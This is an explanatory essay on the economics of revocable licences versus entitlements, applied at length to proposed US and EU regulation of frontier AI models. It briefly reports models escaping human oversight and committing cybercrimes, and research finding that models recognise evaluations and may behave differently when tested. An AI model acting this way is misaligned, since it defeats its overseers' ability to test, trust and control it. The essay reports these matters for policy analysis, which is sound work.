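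E[max(D, P)] ≥ max(E[D], E[P])

Here D and P are the uncertain second-period benefits of developing and preserving the land, and E is the average over the possible outcomes. Option value is the gap between the two sides. According to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, it depends on three conditions: uncertainty, an irreversible decision, and a chance to learn more.

Fisher's planner learns by waiting, but a regulator often can't, because much of the evidence about a reactor or a medicine comes from people using it. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* shows that the case for holding back can disappear when only an irreversible commitment produces the information, and gives the release of genetically modified organisms as an example. A revocable licence partly avoids this problem, since the state can allow the activity, learn from it and still stop it.

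Suppose a technology would bring a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, but there is a 20 per cent chance that it will prove harmful and cause a loss of 60 in the second period instead. After the first period, the regulator learns whether it is harmful. If the company has a permanent entitlement, the technology is worth 10 + (0.8 × 10) − (0.2 × 60) = 6 on average. If the regulator can revoke the licence when the technology proves harmful, it prevents the loss, and the technology is worth 10 + (0.8 × 10) = 18 on average. The power to revoke is therefore worth 12, the average loss it prevents.

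The power to revoke can also help applicants. If the possible loss were 100, a permanent entitlement would be worth −2, so a state that could offer nothing else should refuse permission. A revocable licence would still be worth 18, so the state could grant one.

Stopping an activity usually costs something, however. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, show that a regulator should refuse an activity outright only if it would do more harm than good on average and the cost of undoing it later is above a certain threshold. In the example with a loss of 100, the threshold is 90, because above that a 20 per cent chance of bearing the shutdown cost outweighs the 18 that the licence is otherwise worth. They also find that the threshold rises when the activity will last longer or its effects are more uncertain. A revocable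 licence is therefore especially suitable for a long-lived, poorly understood technology, as long as shutting it down costs little.

### Whether anyone finds the danger in time

The gain of 12 assumes that the regulator always discovers the harm in time. If it does so in only half of cases, an average loss of 6 remains, the licence is worth 12, and the gain over an entitlement falls to 6. If the regulator also mistakenly revoked a quarter of the licences for safe technologies, it would lose an average benefit of 2, leaving a gain of 4. If nobody can stop the harm once it has begun, as may happen after a developer releases a model's weights, the gain is zero.

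The rules also affect the chance of discovering harms, because companies decide how hard to look for them. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a company that divides a fixed budget between developing a product and studying its possible harms. The more it spends on studying harms, the less likely it is to finish the product. The regulator can investigate only after the launch, and can then fine the company or ban the product.

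They find that if the rules lead the regulator to act efficiently after the launch, the company has no reason to study harms before it. If the likely harm is modest, the regulator will leave the product on sale unless it learns something bad, so evidence of harm can only bring a fine. If the likely harm is large, the regulator will ban the product unless someone shows how harmful it is. The company could avoid the ban by providing that evidence, but the efficient fine would then take all its profit. To get companies to study harms early, the state has to accept somewhat worse decisions later, for example by limiting fines when the likely harm is large.

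The result weakens the case for revocable licences, since their value comes from learning. But it applies to products that companies cannot easily modify, and to regulators that cannot investigate before launch. A regulator such as the FDA, which can demand trials before approval, does not have to rely on the company's willingness to study harms. In the model, each company facing competition spends less on studying harms because it fears falling behind, but total spending can rise because more companies are studying them.

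### What the company stands to lose

Suppose a project costs 100 to build and then earns 12 a year for ever. An investor who discounts future income at 8 per cent a year values it at 12/0.08 = 150 and builds it. If there is a 5 per cent chance each year that the state will revoke the licence without compensation, the investor has to add that risk to the discount rate, which becomes 13 per cent. The project is then worth 12/0.13, or about 92, so the investor doesn't build it. The investor breaks even at a revocation risk of 4 per cent a year.

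The public may pay for the risk of revocation even if the state never revokes a permission. Without that risk, a company would build a project that earned at least 8 a year. With a 5 per cent risk, the project would have to earn 13, so companies would have to charge much higher prices or stay out of the industry.

If the state promises to repay the 100 whenever it revokes the licence, the investor's expected income rises by 5 a year, and the project is worth 17/0.13, or about 131. A promise to repay only 20 would be enough for the investor to break even, because it adds 1 a year and makes the project worth 13/0.13, or 100.

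A steady risk gives the company no reason to delay, because it will know no more next year than it does now, but a pending decision can. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the legislature will ban the technology next year, and that permission will be permanent if it does not. Building now is worth about 36, net of cost. Waiting a year, and building only if there is no ban, is worth about 42. The company therefore waits, even though it would make money on average by building today. Fisher shows that the investor's option to wait and the planner's option to preserve the land are mathematically the same. Uncertainty that makes the state want to keep its options open can also make investors want to wait.

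### Hold-up

A government that can revoke a licence in response to bad news can also use that power to extract money. Once the company has built the project, the 100 is sunk, and the company will keep operating as long as its revenue exceeds its running costs. The government could threaten to revoke the licence unless the company paid 10 a year. The company would pay, because keeping 2 a year is better than nothing, but it would never have built the project for 2 a year. Economists call this *hold-up*. An honest government suffers from it too if it can't convince investors that its successors will be honest, which is close to Bentham's worry about insecurity.

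Robert Pindyck argued in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* that investments are especially sensitive to risk when companies cannot recover them. He concluded that a government seeking more of these investments may do better to offer stable, credible policies than tax incentives. Narrow grounds for revocation and a hearing before an independent tribunal make a licence more credible, because a minister who only wants money will struggle to prove that a plant is dangerous.

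The state could go further and promise never to revisit its approval. Ottaviani and Wickelgren find that this can be worthwhile only if the activity benefits other people in ways the company cannot profit from. The company may then refuse a risk that would be worth taking for society. A milder promise would be to revoke approval only when the harm is serious. But outsiders would find it hard to check whether the regulator was keeping that promise, whereas they can easily see whether it has reversed an approval at all.

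*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) concludes that companies do too little testing when a successful product would benefit many people besides its maker, and that the state should encourage them with lenient standards for both approval and withdrawal. When those wider benefits are small, companies tend to test too much, and the state should make them liable for harm. This supports leniency more for a pandemic vaccine than for a slightly better sweetener. The model represents danger only as an average, so it gives little guidance on products that might cause a catastrophe.

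Companies can also put pressure on the state by making their activities harder to stop. The US Federal Trade Commission let Facebook buy the messaging service WhatsApp for $19 billion in 2014, then sued six years later over that purchase and another. By then Facebook had begun integrating its platform with WhatsApp's, which would have made a break-up more expensive. (The Commission lost at trial in 2025.) Ottaviani and Wickelgren show that a company will make its activity more expensive to undo than is best for society if the regulator cannot commit in advance to ignoring that cost.

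They also describe a benefit of the threat. If only the company knows how harmful its activity is, it may behave better in order to persuade the regulator to leave it alone. They suggest that Facebook may have had this in mind when it limited how often people could forward messages on WhatsApp.

### Should the state repay the loss?

The law professor Louis Kaplow made the best-known case against routine compensation for legal change. His paper *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* argues that the risk of a new law is in many ways like any other business risk. Governments do not normally compensate an ice-cream maker for a cold summer, and they leave investors to decide how much of that risk to take. His *Government Relief for Risk Associated with Government Action* adds that relief is inefficient because it shields people from some of the effects of their own actions. For instance,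 a company that knows it will get its money back has less reason to choose a design that is likely to stay safe.

The example of the project that costs 100 partly supports him. If the 5 per cent is exactly the chance that the plant will become too dangerous to run, then 92 is also the plant's true value to society, and building it would waste 8. A promise to repay the 100 would still get it built, because the company would then value it at 131, but taxpayers would bear the difference.

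The answer changes if the plant also gives other people benefits worth 3 a year that the company cannot charge for. The plant is then worth 15/0.13, or about 115, to society, but the company still won't build it without compensation. The table compares three kinds of permission for this plant. It assumes that once the plant becomes dangerous, running it costs society either 2 or 30 a year more than it brings in.

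| Permission | Does the company build? | Net value to society if the later loss is 2 a year | Net value if it is 30 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocable, no payment | No | 0 | 0 |
| Permanent entitlement | Yes | About 6 | About −129 |
| Revocable, with slightly more than 20 repaid | Yes | About 15 | About 15 |

A permanent entitlement is better than a revocable licence that nobody wants if the danger is mild, but disastrous if the danger is severe. A revocable licence with modest compensation is the best of the three in both cases, although the table leaves out the cost of raising the money through taxes.

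Kaplow could reply that the state should simply pay the company for the benefits it brings to others, and that would also work. Ottaviani and Wickelgren note that the state can pay the company either at the start or only if it reverses its approval. So compensating the company for a reversal is one of several ways to make a good project profitable, and the company has no claim to compensation on these grounds if the project was bad.

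Kaplow's argument is much weaker when applied to hold-up. An investor can reduce the risk that a plant proves dangerous by choosing a safer design, but no design protects against a government that wants money. Taking the profits of a safe plant also prevents no harm to society. Kaplow (2003) later set out a wider framework that includes how such policies affect the government itself. A government may revoke too readily if it never has to pay compensation, but it may keep a dangerous plant open to protect its budget if it always has to pay. The German rule that makes payment depend on why the licence ended is a sensible response to both problems.

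Kaplow also relies on private markets to spread the risk. Masur and Nash (2010), in *The Institutional Dynamics of Transition Relief*, ask whether those markets can spread it well enough, and who should decide on relief if they can't. Insurers may find it hard to price the risk that a regulator will revoke a particular licence, especially when the company knows more about its plant than they do. This matters less for a large energy company, whose shareholders can hold other investments, than for a taxi driver who has put all his savings into one medallion.

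*On Optimal Legal Change* (Shavell, 2008) gives a separate reason for sometimes leaving existing holders alone. People who obeyed the old rule have already produced some of the new rule's intended benefit, and they would have to pay again to obey the new one. Suppose an old filter removes 90 tonnes of a factory's pollution, a new one removes 95, and both cost the same. A new factory should fit the new filter. An existing factory would have to pay full price to remove five more tonnes, so the state might reasonably exempt it, a policy known as *grandfathering*. The NRC applies similar reasoning under its backfit rule when it asks whether a change to an old plant is worth its cost. The argument fails if the old equipment turns out to give no protection, because past compliance has then achieved nothing.

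### The transitional gains trap

Compensation becomes harder to refuse when people have bought their licences from someone else. *The Transitional Gains Trap* (Tullock, 1975) tried to explain why many government schemes that seem designed to help an industry do not appear to make anyone in it rich. Suppose a city limits the number of taxis, which raises the income from each licence by $8,000 a year. At a discount rate of 8 per cent, the licence will sell for $100,000. The first holder, who got it for nothing, sells it and keeps the money. The buyer earns only an ordinary return on the $100,000, while passengers go on paying higher fares. If the city lifts the limit, the buyer loses $100,000 despite never having had the windfall.

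Kay (2004), in *Nobody wins when there are too few taxis*, thought the effects of limiting taxi licences were irreversible. He argued that a gradual phase-out doesn't solve the problem, because nobody will pay much for a licence that is sure to lose its value. He praised an idea from Dublin to give existing operators new licences to sell to newcomers. That would have softened the operators' losses while putting more taxis on the road.

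Kay was too pessimistic. In 2000 an Irish court ruled against the Dublin plan, and the government opened the trade to every qualified applicant without buying out the existing licences. It later made fairly small payments to holders who had suffered hardship. Ride-hailing companies ended the American version of the trap, even though no one abolished medallions.

The trap depends on scarcity. If the state licenses everyone who meets its safety standard, a licence has little resale value, and a holder who loses it loses only what it has invested in the activity. Capping the number of licences makes each one valuable and gives holders another reason to fight any change. Auctioning the licences lets the state collect the windfall, but the first holders will resist losing them just as strongly because they have paid full price. An annual fee works better, since the holder stops paying when the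 licence ends.

### Coase and the airwaves

Some economists think the state should make certain licences more secure and let people trade them freely. When Ronald Coase wrote about radio in 1959, the Federal Communications Commission reserved each band of frequencies for a particular use, such as television, and held hearings to decide who would get each licence (*Beyond Coase*). Officials believed that broadcasters would otherwise drown each other out. Coase saw that property owners could limit such conflicts through prices, according to *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase* (Hazlett, Porter and Smith, 2009).

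If a television station earns $5 million a year from a frequency and a telephone company could earn $20 million, both gain if the station sells, and officials do not have to work out which use is better. ITIF (2023), a technology-policy think tank, argues that secure licences also encourage holders to use their frequencies efficiently, because they can sell or lease what they don't need. Policy experts ridiculed Coase's proposal for auctions, and the Commission did not hold its first until July 1994.

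Some valuable uses of spectrum need no exclusive rights. The Hudson Institute's *The Economic Value of Property Rights Concepts in Spectrum* finds that unlicensed spectrum, which carries Wi-Fi, also has large and rapidly growing value. But Wi-Fi works at short range, where interference is easier to manage, so its success does not show that mobile networks could do without licences.

Weyl and Zhang (2022) describe a more general problem in *Depreciating Licenses*. Long licences encourage investment but make it harder to move a resource to someone who would use it better. Short licences do the reverse. The project that costs 100 shows why investors dislike short terms. Under a secure ten-year licence, it would be worth only 81, and the company would need fifteen years to recover its money. Milgrom, Weyl and Zhang note that American spectrum licences have traditionally run for ten or fifteen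 years to encourage investment.

Weyl and Zhang propose a licence whose holder regularly names a price at which it must sell the licence to any buyer, and pays a percentage of that price as a fee. If the fee is 10 per cent, a holder who names $200 million pays $20 million a year. A higher price would raise the fee, but a lower one would risk having to sell the licence for less than it is worth to the holder. Holders therefore have some reason to name an honest price, and they still have an incentive to invest.

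This would do little to reduce danger, because a new owner may run the same plant in the same way. The state could in principle buy the licence at the named price and close the plant, so that compensation would be settled in advance. But a holder who expected this would name a very high price for a year or two, and taxpayers would be paying to end a hazard.

Coase's case for property concerns conflicts between people who can bargain. Two radio stations can negotiate over interference, and either can switch off its transmitter. A reactor's neighbours are too numerous to negotiate with its operator, as Calabresi and Melamed argued of accident victims, and they cannot undo an accident. A state could still give a company some security by promising never to give its licence to a rival, while keeping the power to revoke the licence for safety.

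### How much does regulatory risk reduce investment?

Good estimates of this cost are scarce because governments rarely make a licence easier to revoke while leaving everything else the same. After a serious accident, for example, a state may revoke licences more readily, but investors may also stay away because the accident has frightened them or their customers, and it is hard to tell the two effects apart.

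Some evidence, however, suggests that companies do behave as option theory assumes. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* found that the theory explained the size and timing of investments in Canadian copper mines well, and rejected the rule of building whenever the expected value exceeds the cost. The study did not measure regulatory risk. On the benefit side, the OECD describes research on Costa Rican forests in which option value justified preserving more forest but mattered less than how researchers valued the forest's ordinary benefits. Regulators may likewise gain more from better estimates of harm than from refined calculations of option value.

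The record of actual revocations suggests that the risk to investors is often small. Even if the NRC revoked one operating licence in every thousand reactor-years, far more often than it has so far, the project worth 150 would still be worth 148, and the risk would be well below the break-even rate of 4 per cent. This estimate understates the total risk because long suspensions and slow renewals also cost money. It also assumes that each revocation is independent of the others, which was not true in the German phase-out. A company that owned several of the reactors shut in 2011 could not offset its loss on one with its earnings from another.

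## Should AI developers need a licence or have a right to deploy?

No American statute requires a licence to train or release a frontier model, a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. In Hohfeld's terms, developers have a bare liberty, which Congress could limit whenever it chose. Some people want Congress to replace that liberty with a revocable licence because they think a new model could be as dangerous as a nuclear reactor. Others want to turn it into an entitlement because they distrust the officials who would grant the licences. By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three serious bills to control the release of frontier models, but none had become law. Montana had already passed a law supporting the entitlement position.

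### The case for a licence

The best-known early case for licensing is *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, including staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It argues that developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, so people may find dangerous abilities only after its release. Developers also struggle to prevent misuse, because users find ways round the safeguards. Dangerous abilities can spread quickly, since other people may copy a model's *weights* (the numbers that training produces) or build a similar model.

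Anderljung and colleagues wanted the government to set safety standards, make developers register and report, and enforce the standards. Their strongest form of enforcement was to require a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and perhaps to develop one at all. They thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest activities, where other kinds of regulation seemed inadequate.

By their argument, fines and lawsuits might not be enough. A company that had caused thousands of deaths could not compensate for them, and punishing it would not remove copies of the model from other people's computers. A licence requires a decision while the company still controls the model. It also puts the burden of proof on the people who know most about the model.

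Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a similar proposal to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. He wanted an agency that licenses AI work above a certain scale and "can take that license away and ensure compliance with safety standards". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who also testified, favoured a safety review before wide deployment, like the FDA's. Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed, and asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself.

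A 2024 bill in the U.S. Congress would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, certain chips and rented computing power, but it did not pass. The federal government then turned against such ideas and opposed states that tried to regulate frontier AI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Altman also changed his mind, telling senators in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

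Accidents revived the demand for binding rules. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups cited recent cases of models escaping human oversight and committing cybercrimes. They argued that voluntary agreements bind companies only as far as the companies allow, and asked for mandatory government standards and compulsory independent audits. A legislature could require both without licensing anyone, so the case for licences also depends on the claim that some models are too dangerous to release until somebody has checked them.

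### What the licence would permit

A licence for the *developer* would resemble an airline's certificate. The regulator would assess whether the company can keep its weights secure, test its models competently and respond to accidents. The company could then release many models under one licence, which suits an industry that updates its products every few weeks. But revoking the licence would stop the company's safe models along with the dangerous one, and regulators are reluctant to use such a broad power.

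A licence for each *training run* would take effect earliest, before anyone could steal the finished model or lose control of it. The regulator would have to decide before knowing what the model could do, so it would probably rely on the amount of computation. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in its July version, defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, including later modifications. Officials can check this number fairly easily, but as methods improve, developers will need less computation to produce the same abilities.

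A licence for each *deployment* lets the regulator test the finished model and so base its decision on better evidence. But it is hard to define deployment. A company may use a model internally for months, to write code or do research, before selling access to it. The July bill treats a model as deployed only when the developer makes it available to somebody else, and doesn't count sharing it mainly for development or evaluation. Under that definition, a licence for deployment alone wouldn't cover the dangers of internal use.

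Updates also pose a problem, as they do for nuclear plants. Under the July bill, releasing a model's weights or letting customers fine-tune it is a "substantial modification" if the change requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A licensing scheme could require new approval for the same changes.

### The bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main bills. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

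Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It is the only one of the three that Hashim and colleagues call a full licensing regime, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would test the models. If the Act set no appeal procedure of its own, a developer could ask a federal court to overturn an arbitrary refusal under general administrative law, which counts an approval as a licence. However, judges usually defer to agencies on technical questions, so a developer whose case depended on disputed test results would often lose.

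The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies deployed them, even internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. This comes close to licensing. The main difference seems to be that a developer whose model met the standards could deploy it unless the Secretary objected.

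The Secretary could also issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the SAFE AI Act became law, although most of the Act's other measures would take 18 months to start. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes this power as "targeted" at models that pose a serious and immediate danger, and as subject to due process. As with MONITOR, general administrative law would apply wherever the final bill did not set its own procedure.

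The draft goes beyond ordinary safety licensing by allowing the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, to enforce limits on how fast companies' models grow in capability. A developer might then have to stop even if none of its models had failed a test. The draft would also hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

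Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act does not require approval before release and sets no binding federal safety standards. Its July version, which Trahan drew up with the Republican Jay Obernolte, has detailed rules for stopping a model. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

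The July bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving help with a weapon that is not publicly available, by carrying out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control.

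A provisional order could be based on a preliminary determination, but would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. Every order would have to state what the developer must do to get it lifted. The developer could ask for an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary would carry the burden of proof, and then go to the federal courts in Washington. Deployment is the default under these rules. A nuclear operator has to satisfy the regulator before restarting after a shutdown, whereas the developer would only have to wait for the order to expire if the Secretary could not prove the danger again.

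The July bill also made these orders the only way for any federal actor to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. In Hohfeld's terms, that would give developers an immunity against every other agency. It would protect them from ad hoc restrictions, but an agency that noticed a danger first could do little except alert the Secretary.

The July bill would require verifiers, not developers, to hold a revocable licence. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verifier to assess their precautions. The regulator would have to revoke a verifier's licence if the verifier lost its independence or if new technology made its methods obsolete. If a model it had verified proved inadequately protected, the verifier could keep its licence only by showing that it had found the flaw and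 recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to act. This would give verifiers a strong reason to report faults, but it may also lead them to recommend every fix they can think of to protect themselves.

Verifiers would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This utilitarian test could allow a very useful model to be more dangerous than a trivial one, even though the benefits would go largely to the model's users and a catastrophe could harm anyone.

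The three bills have different consequences when officials are slow. Under MONITOR an unapproved model stays off the market and the developer bears the burden of delay, while under FRONTIER the model is released and the public bears the risk. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release but would not let it block them. Developers could also release a model if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute points out that the safeguard therefore depends on CAISI having enough staff. A hostile administration could let models through without evaluation by cutting CAISI's budget.

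Senate negotiators have also discussed a draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). LawAI, a legal research group, objected to the breadth of a similar override in a compromise bill between Obernolte and Trahan, but thought a version with a narrower override and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

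Anthropic has circulated a draft under which the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries (TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026)). Hashim argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. The thresholds can't be the whole problem, because FRONTIER's July version used nearly the same ones. A high threshold does more harm when the law also prevents the government from using its other powers.

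### The right to compute

Montana's Right to Compute Act, which Governor Greg Gianforte signed in April 2025, protects the private ownership and use of "computational resources" for lawful purposes. Government restrictions that infringe people's fundamental rights to property and free expression must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". Courts apply much the same test, known as *strict scrutiny*, to laws that restrict speech because of its content.

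This puts the burden of proof on the state, whereas a licensing scheme puts it on the developer. Suppose Montana required a licence to train any model above a certain size. Preventing mass deaths is surely a compelling interest, but the state would also have to show that audits, reporting or liability would not be enough to prevent an accident that had not yet happened. A state with good evidence that a particular model was dangerous could probably restrict it, but a general licensing requirement would be much harder to defend.

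The Act does allow some regulation. It lists several compelling interests, including protecting people from fraud and harmful deepfakes, and it requires anyone who uses AI to control critical infrastructure to have a risk management policy.

Supporters have promoted the idea elsewhere. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which writes model bills for conservative state legislators, adopted a version in 2025. Legislators proposed a statute in Ohio and a state constitutional amendment in New Hampshire.

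Montana's law gives developers less security than its name suggests. It binds Montana's authorities, but a federal licensing law would override it. A later Montana legislature could also repeal it, so a constitutional amendment would give firmer protection. The Act also protects only use for "lawful purposes". If a later statute made it unlawful to deploy a model without a licence, lawyers could argue about whether an unlicensed developer had a lawful purpose.

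### Prior approval and free speech

A federal entitlement would more likely come from the First Amendment. American courts are very suspicious of laws that make people get permission before they speak. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's film licensing system because an exhibitor could wait months for a court to hear its case. The Court held that a censor must carry the burden of proof, decide quickly and obtain a prompt ruling from a judge.

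This protects AI models only if releasing one is speech. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program, which federal rules treated as a weapon that needed an export licence. A panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco held in 1999 that source code was speech and that the rules gave officials too much discretion. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing.

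Bernstein's argument works less well for a frontier model. Programmers read each other's source code to learn how something works, but nobody can read hundreds of billions of weights that way. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that code is speech but applied a less demanding test to regulation of what code does. Courts would probably apply that test to a licence that depended on whether a model could break into power stations, but not to one that depended on whether its answers were misleading or offensive.

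Courts have not settled whether a model's answers are speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output is speech, in an early ruling in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. Users also have a right to receive information, which might matter more than any right the developer has. Banning a model that millions of people use to write and learn would affect a lot of ordinary expression.

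If *Freedman* applies, FRONTIER's July procedure comes fairly close to satisfying it, because the Secretary carries the burden of proof and the orders soon expire. Its weak point is that the developer has to request a hearing, whereas *Freedman* required the censor to go to court. A law like MONITOR, which forbids release without prior approval, would need short deadlines and quick judicial review to be reasonably safe from a *Freedman* challenge.

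### Licences as a political weapon

Writers at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, object to AI licensing because officials could use it to retaliate against companies whose opinions, products or donations the government dislikes. Reich had the same worry about doctors, but AI companies' products also answer political questions. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies not to buy models that he considered "woke". A licensing office would let a president with such views, or the opposite ones, pressure the developer of every model on the market.

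Broadcasting shows that the fear is realistic. In September 2025 the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, Brendan Carr, publicly suggested that television stations could face consequences over remarks by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel. ABC took Kimmel's programme off the air for several days. The Commission had not revoked any licences, and federal law forbids it to censor broadcasts.

The courts offer some protection. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that a regulator may not coerce the companies it oversees into punishing somebody else's speech. But a company waiting for approval of its next product may well prefer to give in quietly.

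Supporters of a licensing statute can reply that officials already have this kind of influence. The Trump administration has been reviewing frontier models under a framework that *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) calls a de facto licensing system. When that paper was published, the framework had not been, and it was unclear which models it covered or who had access to it. A developer can hardly prove that officials broke a rule that neither it nor a judge can read. A statute that listed the grounds for a decision, set a deadline and allowed an appeal would leave less room for retaliation. Cato's argument is therefore strongest against broad discretion, and it counts against informal permission at least as much as against a licence.

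### A right that needs a permit

American gun law shows that a licence can coexist with a constitutional right. New York used to grant a licence to carry a concealed handgun in public only to people with "proper cause", which its courts took to mean a special need for self-protection. Officials could therefore refuse a law-abiding adult who wanted a gun for general safety. In *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that this requirement violated the right to bear arms. Five other states and the District of Columbia had similar rules.

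The Court still allowed states to require gun permits. It distinguished New York's discretionary system from those of 43 other states, where officials generally had to issue a permit to anyone who met set conditions, such as passing a background check or a safety course. Justice Thomas, writing for the majority, saw nothing to suggest that those systems were unconstitutional, because they seemed to rely on "narrow, objective, and definite standards", a phrase he took from a 1969 case about permits for protest marches. He also warned that long waits or exorbitant fees could still make a permit system unlawful.

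The state can also take away a person's guns. In *United States v. Rahimi* (2024), the Court allowed the government to temporarily disarm a man after a judge had found that he posed a credible threat to his former girlfriend. So the holder of a constitutional right may need a licence to exercise it and may temporarily lose the use of it, as long as officials apply definite criteria and establish the facts.

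Congress could license AI developers in the same way. It could list the required security measures, tests and insurance, and oblige the regulator to approve every qualifying applicant within, say, 60 days. A developer that met the conditions would then be entitled to a licence, whatever it thought of the president. That would answer much of Cato's objection and a good part of the free-speech objection.

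The criteria would be hard to write because nobody has a test of whether a model is safe that is as definite as checking a criminal record or a course certificate. If Congress lists only things that are easy to check, a dangerous model may pass them all. If it also requires the model to be "acceptably safe", officials regain the kind of discretion that *Bruen* took away in gun permitting. Gun permits mostly assess the person rather than the gun, so the comparison works best for a licence for the developer. Definite rules about locks, staff and records are much easier to write than rules about what a new model might do.

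### Would licensing work?

Critics have argued since 2023 that licensing would protect large companies from competition. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, replied to Anderljung and colleagues that strict licensing would concentrate power in a few hands, and that governments should regulate how people use models instead of who may build them. The cost of compliance supports the argument about competition. If approval costs $20 million, a company with revenue of $10 billion spends 0.2% of it on approval, while a start-up with revenue of $50 million spends 40%.

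Supporters of licensing usually answer the concern that it would favour large companies by proposing to exempt small ones. Under the July version of FRONTIER, a developer had to publish a safety framework only if it had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, so the requirement would cover few start-ups. Safety licences also need not be limited in number, as taxi medallions are. Altman's change of mind also counts against the critics' view, because OpenAI would presumably have kept supporting licensing if it expected to gain much from it.

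However, a threshold based on size makes it hard to protect new companies and still cover every dangerous model, because small companies can build dangerous models too. Under the July bill, officials could raise the thresholds for computation and spending but not lower them. If developers found a way to train dangerous models with less computation or money, officials would have to ask Congress to change the law.

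A second worry is that safety tests are unreliable. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but if testers find none, they may not have tried hard enough. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could tell tests from ordinary use far better than chance, though not quite as well as people.

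An imperfect test can still be worth having. Suppose that 5 in every 100 new models are dangerous, and that a test catches four of these but also fails 10 of the 95 safe ones. A regulator that relied on the test would block 14 models, most of them safe, but only about 1 per cent of the models it allowed would be dangerous, down from 5 per cent without the test. That trade-off may be justified if a dangerous model could kill thousands of people and a safe one can be retested within weeks, but not if the likely harm is modest.

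Supporters also want the government to improve the tests. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government should do the checking itself at first, because there is not yet a market of independent private assessors, and hand the work to approved assessors as that market develops. This seems more realistic than making large companies hire assessors when so few exist. But it would be hard for the government, which has to compete with those companies for the same experts.

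Bad tests do more damage if passing them protects the company. A developer with an official approval may relax, and a court may be slower to blame it for an accident. The SAFE AI draft partly avoids this by making developers liable for harm their models cause to third parties, so they would still have a reason to look for dangers that the official tests missed.

Domestic licensing also doesn't directly restrict developers abroad. Chinese companies release capable open-weight models that anyone can download and run, and an American regulator can't block a release by refusing a licence if the company never applies for one. Critics say that if licensing slowed American developers by a year, rivals who take fewer precautions would gain the lead.

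Supporters can reply that a country can require licences for foreign products sold in its market as well as for its own producers. The FDA, for example, inspects foreign medicines as well as American ones. A law could keep an unlicensed foreign model out of most commercial use by forbidding cloud companies and businesses to offer it. It would not stop a criminal who had downloaded the weights from using the model. But the most capable models pose the newest dangers, and a country that makes them can prevent the accidents its own companies would cause, whatever other countries do. How much delay is worth accepting for this depends on how far behind foreign developers are and how long each approval takes, so the critics' case is stronger if the regulator is slow.

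### Europe's third design

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based, but does not require a licence. All providers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. The Act sets stricter duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of FRONTIER's July threshold.

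The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold or learning that it will. It must then test the model, reduce its serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. It does not have to wait for an answer before releasing the model. The company is therefore at liberty to deploy, subject to these duties, and the Commission has to find any problem and act on it.

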